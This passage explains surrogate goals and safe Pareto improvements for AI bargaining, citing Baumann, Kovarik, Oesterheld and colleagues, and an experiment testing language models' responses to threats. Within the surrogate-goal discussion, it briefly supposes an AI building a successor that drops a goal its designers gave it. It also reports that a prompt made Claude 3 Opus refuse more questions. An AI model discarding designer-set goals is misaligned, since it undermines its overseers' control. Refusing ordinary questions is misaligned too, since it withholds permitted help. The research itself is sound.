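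AI systems may have better options, because their designers could build in the surrogate goal from the start and a threatener might be able to verify it by running an accurate simulation. Clifton suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a target prove it has the surrogate goal without revealing whether it would give in. But such a proof requires a definite claim, and Clifton thinks advanced AI systems are unlikely to have easily identifiable goals.

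### What the threatener knows

A threatener may know better than the target how much it would lose by carrying out a threat. Carrying out a death threat might ruin one threatener's reputation and barely harm another. If the threatener would lose less by attacking the original goal than the surrogate, it will attack the original goal. The target can make this less likely by choosing a surrogate that is more attractive to threaten, but a threatener that would lose less by carrying out its threat can also demand more.

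Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this trade-off. Let *T* be the harm to the target if the threatener carries out a threat against the original goal, and *p* the probability that it does. A surrogate goal reduces the target's expected harm by *p* × *T* multiplied by the probability that the threatener loses less by attacking the surrogate than the original goal. Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution to estimate what the target loses by having a surrogate. If the threat is fully credible, each unit by which the surrogate reduces the threatener's loss increases the target's concession by half a unit.

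In his example, the threatener's payoffs from carrying out the two threats vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate is better for the threatener by an average of *μ*. For a fully credible threat, his formulas give these values:

| *μ* | Chance that the surrogate draws the threat | Expected bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |

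If *p* × *T* is 1, the target gains a net 0.22 at *μ* = 0 and 0.16 at *μ* = 1, but at *μ* = 2 it is better off without a surrogate goal. If *p* × *T* is 10, the most attractive of the three surrogates is the best for the target, with a net gain of about 8.2. The trade-off is therefore much more favourable for catastrophic threats, which are the ones CLR worries about, than for minor ones.

A threatener may also be unsure how much the target cares about the surrogate. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, shows that a cautious threatener may need a large extra incentive to threaten the surrogate instead of the original goal. In one example, the threatener gets 1 − 1/*x* from threatening a goal of vulnerability *x*, so it strongly wants to avoid goals that turn out to be almost invulnerable. If it knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, but the logarithm of its estimate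 for the surrogate has a standard deviation of 1, the surrogate's median vulnerability must be more than 1.65 times that of the original goal. With a standard deviation of 2, the factor rises to 7.4, which would badly weaken the target's bargaining position. A threatener that cared only about average vulnerability would need no such margin, and Baumann leaves open which case is more realistic.

### Surrogates for surrogates

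Once Alice dreads platinum spheres, she has the same reason to protect herself from threats to make them as she once had to protect herself from threats to her life. She might adopt a second surrogate goal to shield the first, or delete the first. Yudkowsky rejected his own decoy, a paper the AI would dread, for this reason. The AI would realise that the paper would exist only because the AI's goals single it out, and would build a successor that did not care about the paper.

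Clifton warns that a series of surrogates could become a serious disadvantage, because each must be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last. Suppose that in his game, each new surrogate reduces the threatener's loss from a refused threat by another 0.1. After ten surrogates, threatening is worthwhile if the chance that the delegate gives in exceeds 16.7%. After twenty, the threatener loses nothing when a threat fails, so threatening is worthwhile if there is any chance that the delegate will give in.

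Baumann answers that the agent should commit to keeping its new goals, for instance by valuing them for their own sake, though he admits that it might later discover good reasons to change them. An updateless agent would not need to change its goals. It could respond to threats about the sphere as if it cared, because that policy best protects what it really values.

Yudkowsky instead suggests choosing an event that nobody cares about but that would probably happen at least once anyway. Deleting the goal would not prevent the event, so the AI would have a reason to keep the goal. The designers would have to give the goal a low enough weight that the AI spent only a little effort preventing the event. These answers make the regress look avoidable, provided the commitment or policy survives when the AI redesigns itself.

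### Kovarik's objection

In a 2021 critique that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among writings on surrogate goals, Vojta Kovarik argued that one must also consider what both sides do before they meet. The idea works fully as intended only if everyone otherwise acts as though surrogate goals did not exist, and the target has an incentive to act differently. In Clifton's game, the target loses nothing by refusing a surrogate threat and loses 5 by giving in, so it would prefer a delegate that always refuses. A threatener that expects this has no reason to threaten the surrogate and may threaten the true goal instead.

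Kovarik illustrates this with bandits who rob caravans. The bandits can use real weapons or harmless ones, which the caravan has promised to treat as real. Against real weapons, a caravan gets a payoff of 3 by giving in and −2 by resisting. Against harmless weapons, it gets 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting. Resisting is therefore the better policy once more than half of the bandits use harmless weapons. Merchants need not plan this, because caravans that are more willing to resist earn more and their approach spreads. But bandits who can visibly commit in advance do better to keep their real weapons, since this forces the caravan to give in. If each side thinks it has committed first, the caravan resists real weapons and people get hurt.

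One reply is that the caravan must work out how often it would give in if harmless weapons did not exist, and promise to keep to that rate as well as to treat both kinds of weapon alike. Kovarik agreed that such a promise would work but did not see how people or institutions could make it, because a world without harmless weapons might have developed very differently.

Oesterheld found the assumption less unrealistic. An agent that changes its goals immediately will base all its later decisions on the new goals. Two people in a dispute could also sign a contract to pay their lawyers according to the surrogate payoffs. The lawyers would then take the fake harms seriously even if they knew their clients did not. Oesterheld conceded that the clients might want to hire more aggressive lawyers.

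The Center on Long-Term Risk now thinks that a surrogate goal may work only if an AI has it before making any other bargaining commitments. The AI would then have something to lose if its demands provoked a threat. This partly answers Kovarik, but owners could still choose a tougher AI in the first place because they know the surrogate goal will protect them.

### An experiment with language models

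In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond to a harmless threat exactly as they would to a harmful one. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant if the owner refuses, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

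The team sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in, and compared its response to the surrogate threat with its original response to the ordinary one. Some models never gave in to threats in early trials, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. To make the comparison informative, the team therefore had to instruct the models to weigh the downsides and ignore pointless threats.

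They tried four methods:

- a simple prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which trained GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios to answer surrogate threats as it would ordinary ones, leaving 32 for testing;
- a three-step procedure, with separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and respond to the rewritten version;
- the same three steps with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

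The separate prompts address a small-scale version of Kovarik's problem. A model may be less likely to give in to a threat if its prompt indicates that the threat is harmless, so the final prompt does not mention surrogate goals.

Fine-tuning reproduced the original responses most closely. The three-step procedure did almost as well, with or without fine-tuned rewriting, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

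To check for side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not affect the model's choices in these scenarios. The three-step procedure changed the probability of acting by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when models reasoned in writing and by more than 10 when they did not. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. The team favoured the three-step procedure.

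The models in the experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models might follow a simple prompt much better, so the ranking of methods may no longer hold. The experiment also tests only how targets respond. No threatener had to choose between the two threats, and because both threats cost the same, a threatener would have had no reason to switch to the surrogate.

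Real threats may also lack an obvious harmless equivalent. The models could only give in or refuse, but a real business might answer negative advertising with a campaign of its own. It is unclear what the matching response to burning money would be. The team suggests that future experiments could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat, which would come closer to testing threatener-neutrality.

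### Threateners that cannot inspect the target

An acausal threatener cannot inspect or watch its target, so it has to infer whether the target has a surrogate goal by reasoning about what such agents are like. Neither Clifton's game nor Baumann's models cover this case, but some problems Baumann discusses indicate what would have to change.

The longer version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a similar difficulty in a fist fight. People aim for the face because humans in general dislike being punched there. An opponent has little reason to believe one person who claims to dislike a light tap on the chest even more. An acausal threatener that knows only what kinds of agents exist is in the same position, so Alice's private dread of 42.82-centimetre spheres would not affect its choice. For a surrogate to work, most agents like her would have to adopt the same one,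 or surrogates that follow the same rule, and outsiders would have to be able to work out what they were.

Agents that cannot communicate would need a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them. Baumann raises this possibility but finds it hard to see how they would coordinate when the choice of surrogate is so arbitrary. He also considers an indirect surrogate goal, which is whatever the agent would choose if it could work out all the details. This might suit distant agents if careful reasoning led them all to the same answer, but a threatener that could not find the answer could threaten only the original goal. The correlation behind ECL could make adoption more likely, since an agent that adopts a surrogate gets evidence that similar agents do too. A threatener would still need to know which surrogate they chose.

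Threatener-neutrality also becomes harder to achieve, because the target cannot observe how many resources each threat would take to carry out in the threatener's region. The surrogate threat would have to take about as many resources as the original almost anywhere. For example, if the original threat is to simulate suffering minds, the surrogate might be to run equally large computations that contain no minds.

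Kovarik's objection may be weaker in this setting. One commenter on his critique had mainly seen surrogate goals proposed for a single AI that dominates its own civilisation and may have to deal with distant ones. Kovarik agreed that such an AI could more realistically commit to giving in as often as it would have without the surrogate. The threatener would still have to predict both the commitment and the surrogate goal, and there may be limits to what it can learn about either by simulating a distant agent. Threatening what agents of a certain kind usually value takes less specific knowledge, so some distant threateners might know enough to make that threat but too little to redirect it to the surrogate goal.

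## Safe Pareto improvements: whether self-interested agents would adopt them

Surrogate goals are one case of a broader idea, in which agents bargain exactly as they otherwise would but do less harm if bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) first formalised this idea. In its model, each principal hands a decision to a delegate. The principals trust their delegates' judgement but cannot predict what they will do, because many games have several equilibria and no agreed way to choose between them. If the principals could predict the average result, they could agree on something better. Because they can't, they need new instructions that leave every principal at least as well off, however the delegates would have played.

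### The Demand Game

Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or refrain, and can do either with or without raising an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
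| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army than without one, whatever the other country does, so the delegates would end up in one of the four cells at the top left. Those cells form a game of Chicken, in which the countries go to war if both delegates make demands.

The countries can instead tell their delegates not to raise armies, and reward them as if two unarmed demands were a war. The delegates then face the same payoffs as before, including −3 each for a clash. If they would have clashed with armies, they now clash without them, and the countries get 1 each instead of −3. In every other case, each country gets what it would have got otherwise. Each country has to make its instruction conditional on a matching one from the other, because a country that disarms alone gets −5.

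In the equilibrium where both delegates randomise, each demands the desert one time in four, so they go to war one time in 16. The new instructions would then raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know these odds, because neither can lose from the change whatever the chance of war. They also don't need to agree on who deserves the desert, because if Aliceland would have got it by default, it still does. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this a major advantage over rules for fair division, since even advanced AIs may disagree about what is fair.

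### The definition and its limits

Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game that the delegates play under the new instructions. Π(Γ) is the outcome they reach in Γ, and **u** gives the principals' true payoffs. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if **u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) is certain to hold for every principal.

Oesterheld and Conitzer get certainty without predicting either outcome by making two assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another. First, delegates never choose a strictly dominated option (one that is worse than some other option whatever the opponents do), and removing such an option does not affect their choices. Second, if two games have no strictly dominated options and differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs, delegates play them the same way.

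The two assumptions are consistent with each other. Delegates could satisfy both by removing the dominated options, then each following a book that recommends a move for every type of game. Real delegates may not satisfy both. People often choose an option because its name stands out, and the first assumption can fail if delegates can make further commitments of their own. The second exception matters here because CLR is mainly worried about AIs that can make such commitments.

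Even under these assumptions, SPIs can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, even with two players, so no known method is efficient for all large games. Finding an SPI requires fitting the game that remains after removing dominated options back into the original, so that every outcome maps to one at least as good for everyone. The problem becomes easy if the principals can attach any feasible result, including a lottery, to each combination of the delegates' choices, because they can then keep the efficient outcomes and replace the rest.

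Requiring safety also rules out some deals that would benefit both principals on average. Suppose the delegates would reach payoffs of 4 and 0 half the time, and 0 and 4 the other half. Each principal expects 2, so both would gain on average from a guaranteed 3 each. But this deal is not safe, because whoever would have got 4 loses 1. Principals willing to rely on probabilities can sometimes do better than any SPI.

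Some SPIs require only one side to change its instructions, as with a surrogate goal. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource, and the second guards it because the first is tempted to steal. The first robot's owner can forbid theft, which makes guarding unnecessary. The robots must also choose between two projects, and because the ban could affect that choice, the owner adjusts the first robot's goals so that the choice looks the same as before.

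*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to a single principal who decides which game a group of agents will play.

### Two objections

There may be several SPIs, and the parties may disagree about which to use. If the countries in the Demand Game had another unarmed option under which a clash gave Aliceland the desert peacefully, each country would prefer a different SPI. This is the SPI selection problem, and it could reproduce the conflict that SPIs were meant to prevent. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country could accept whatever SPI the other proposes, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. The country would still avoid war, but if the other side expects it to comply, that side has an incentive to propose the SPI that suits it best. If each side expects the other to comply, they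 may still clash.

Oesterheld later raised a different problem, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the "justification gap". The SPI in the Demand Game is at least as good as telling the delegates to play the original game as well as they can. But Aliceland could also have ordered its delegate to invade regardless. If it expects Bobbesia to give way, it expects a payoff of 2, which may be more than it would get from the SPI. Showing that an SPI is better than the default does not explain why Aliceland should give up this other option.

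Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that self-interested principals can sustain an SPI in a program game, where each player submits a program that can read the other programs before acting. Each program plays its part in the SPI if the other program is identical, and otherwise punishes the other player. Nobody gains by submitting a different program, provided the default gives each player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff that the others can force on it. But Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs of this kind can sustain a very wide range of outcomes above the threat points. In the Demand Game each country's threat point is 0, so two programs that always give Aliceland the desert are also an equilibrium. SPIs are therefore compatible with self-interest, but this result gives no reason to expect them over the alternatives.

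### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) addresses both objections. In its model, each player has beliefs about which programs the others will submit, and submits the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The beliefs can be wrong, so the programs can still clash.

In their Scheduling Game, two AI assistants choose a time for their principals to meet, and the meeting happens only if they choose the same slot:

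| Choices | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the first player thinks the second will submit one of two programs. One always chooses slot 2. The other, the flexible program, chooses slot 2 unless it meets a program that always chooses slot 1, in which case it chooses slot 1 too. Always choosing slot 1 gets the first player 3 against the flexible program and 0 against the other, while always choosing slot 2 gets 1 against either. The first player therefore does better by always choosing slot 1 if the probability of facing the flexible program is above one third. If both players reason this way and put that probability at one half, the first always chooses slot 1, the second always chooses slot 2, and both get 0.

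A renegotiation program keeps the player's original program as its default. When it plays against another renegotiation program, it computes what the two defaults would do together. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, they carry it out. Otherwise, they play their defaults. In the Scheduling Game, both could propose slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, which would raise each player's payoff from 0 to 1.

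DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player expects to do at least as well with a renegotiation program as without one, if the player is certain that opponents will not punish renegotiation. This means that an opponent that does not end up renegotiating must treat the program exactly as it would treat the default. To conclude that players will renegotiate, we must also assume that they do so when they expect the same payoff either way. The result helps with the justification gap because any program can serve as the default, including one that always insists on slot 1, so a player can add renegotiation to a tough strategy without giving it up.

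The players still have to propose the same improvement. To make this easier, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list all the improvements it would accept and adjust that list depending on the other program. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap where no player can be made better off without making another worse off.

How much this guarantees depends on the Pareto meet minimum, which is the lowest payoff each player gets across all Pareto-efficient outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no player can gain without another losing. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are meetings in slots 1 and 2, so the Pareto meet minimum is 1 for each player, the same payoff they get from slot 3.

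The main theorem applies when the players' programs are optimal given their beliefs but would leave someone below this minimum. Each player can add outcomes to its list that bring everyone up to the minimum, without raising the opponent's payoff any further. No player expects to lose by doing so, and if all do, everyone gets at least the minimum. The proof requires each player to be certain that opponents will not respond to the longer list by becoming less accommodating. It also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs and submit their programs simultaneously.

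This kind of fallback is harder to exploit than the promise to back down in the 60% example, because the opponent gets no more from it than from conceding everything.

The guarantee is modest. Suppose two states can divide a prize of 10 however they like, and war would leave each with −30. The worst efficient outcome for each state is to get nothing, so the Pareto meet minimum is 0 for both. The states avoid −30 but may still end up with nothing. That would be enough to prevent many s-risks, where avoiding the worst outcomes matters far more than dividing the gains. The guarantee offers much less protection against an agent that values another's suffering. Preventing that suffering would make the agent worse off, so an outcome that includes it may be efficient, and the victim's minimum could therefore be terrible.

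DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight in bargaining problems. For any margin, however small, there are beliefs that satisfy their assumptions and leave every player within that margin of the minimum. The same holds when the players renegotiate for many rounds and must improve on the previous result each time. If each expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round, both make tiny concessions and finish barely above the minimum.

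Lukas Finnveden has since found a weakness in the case for the no-punishment beliefs. The program offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the right kind of renegotiation program, so an opponent risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but one of them is now harder to defend. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that making the offer conditional would solve the problem but hasn't confirmed this.

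### The 2026 agenda

CLR expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, since everyone benefits from them. It still thinks SPIs are worth working on because early AIs or their developers could mistakenly make them impossible or unattractive. CLR calls this SPI lock-out and distinguishes two forms.

In implementation lock-out, an AI loses the ability to use an SPI. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills all the humans. The AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal, even if both sides would benefit. The developers could have avoided this by letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval if no humans were left to give it.

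In incentive lock-out, the AIs could still use an SPI, but at least one of them no longer wants to. The most likely reason is a form of moral hazard. An AI that expects protection from the costs of conflict may demand more, and its counterpart may then refuse to provide that protection. CLR's researchers have proposed two conditions to rule this out:

- Under participation independence, an AI makes the same demands as it would if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
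- Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not take part.

An AI might demand 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI, but only 50% if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse. This AI meets the first condition but fails the second. If a counterpart that demands 50% then declines the SPI, the demands add up to 110% and the two fight without the SPI's protection. If the AI had never counted on an SPI, it would have demanded 50% and they would have avoided the fight.

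Renegotiation programs automatically meet the first condition when players choose them independently. This condition and the beliefs about punishment are together enough for each player to prefer an SPI. It is an open question whether foreknowledge independence is also necessary. If it is, there is a stronger case for giving an AI its surrogate goal before any other bargaining decisions.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current language models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, or overlook SPIs when they would clearly help. It will also test for errors and overconfidence in the models' reasoning about SPIs. The team will start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents. It acknowledges that clear failures may be rare and that results from current models may not carry over to later ones. Training models to avoid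 ruling out SPIs could also backfire if it made them delay commitments that would have supported one.

Even a successful SPI may leave the parties in serious conflict. In one of CLR's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep both demands but replace the doomsday device with an ordinary struggle for control, which both AIs prefer to the original outcome.

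### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Reading another agent's program, or verifying a delegate's altered goals, requires much transparency. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for SPIs based on promises that others can check by watching what happens. Courts or concern for reputation could then enforce these promises.

One of their methods is for the parties to play a "token game". Two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can assert its claim with its navy or with an announcement. Two navies mean war and −10 each, one navy against an announcement yields 5 and 0, and two announcements yield 2 each. The countries agree to write their choices on paper and reveal them together, then settle the dispute by a lottery that depends on what they wrote. The lotteries turn an original payoff of *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so 5 stays at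 5, 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2 and −10 becomes −4. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table has −5.5 for the last figure, but their argument requires −4, which an even lottery between war and joint control would provide.)

War therefore remains possible after a clash on paper. In the Demand Game, a country can pay its delegate as if a harmless clash were a war. In the token game, the countries make the choices themselves, so a clash has to hurt them enough to discourage aggressive choices. The token game requires less transparency than the Demand Game but protects the countries less.

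### Agents that only model each other

None of these models covers agents that can never communicate or observe each other. The definition of an SPI would still apply to them, since it requires only that everyone does at least as well as before. But it is unclear how each agent would know that the other had adopted the same SPI.

Promises that others check afterwards are of little use here because neither agent ever sees what the other did. A token game would also require them to exchange choices and share the result of a lottery. Program games fit better, since each agent could use its model of the other in place of the source code. But the model would have to be detailed, because a renegotiation program needs information about the other side's default, what improvements it would accept, and how it would have responded to a different program. Some program-equilibrium methods use proofs or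 simulations instead of checking for identical code, but they still start from the other agent's program.

The Demand Game shows how much a country could lose by predicting wrongly. Suppose Aliceland expects 0.75 if both countries keep their armies and 1 if both adopt the SPI. If it disarms and Bobbesia does not, it gets −5, which is worse than war. Disarming therefore raises Aliceland's expected payoff only if it is at least 96% sure that Bobbesia has disarmed too. And if Bobbesia can predict that Aliceland will disarm whatever Bobbesia does, it can get 5 by keeping its army. So Aliceland's choice must also depend on what Bobbesia would do.

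The correlation behind ECL could provide some of this assurance, as it might for surrogate goals. It would help most between agents that reason alike, but incompatible demands may be most likely between very different agents, where it would help least. A one-sided SPI such as a surrogate goal avoids the risk of disarming alone, but the other agent still has to predict it.

Distant agents might find it easier to agree on which SPI to use. The Pareto meet minimum depends only on the possible outcomes and how much each side values them, so two agents that knew these things could calculate it separately. However, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the players know each other's payoffs, and distant agents would have to infer them. They would also need to choose the same rule for selecting among acceptable outcomes without discussing it.

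Whether self-interested agents would want to use a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) may depend on their decision theories, since a purely causal agent would see no point in bargaining with someone it cannot affect. The Center on Long-Term Risk, like Kokotajlo, treats becoming updateless as a commitment, so an agent that did this too early could lock out an SPI. Its researchers consider how decision theory affects the incentives to use SPIs an important question, but less urgent or tractable than their others, and they hope to delegate it to future AI research assistants.
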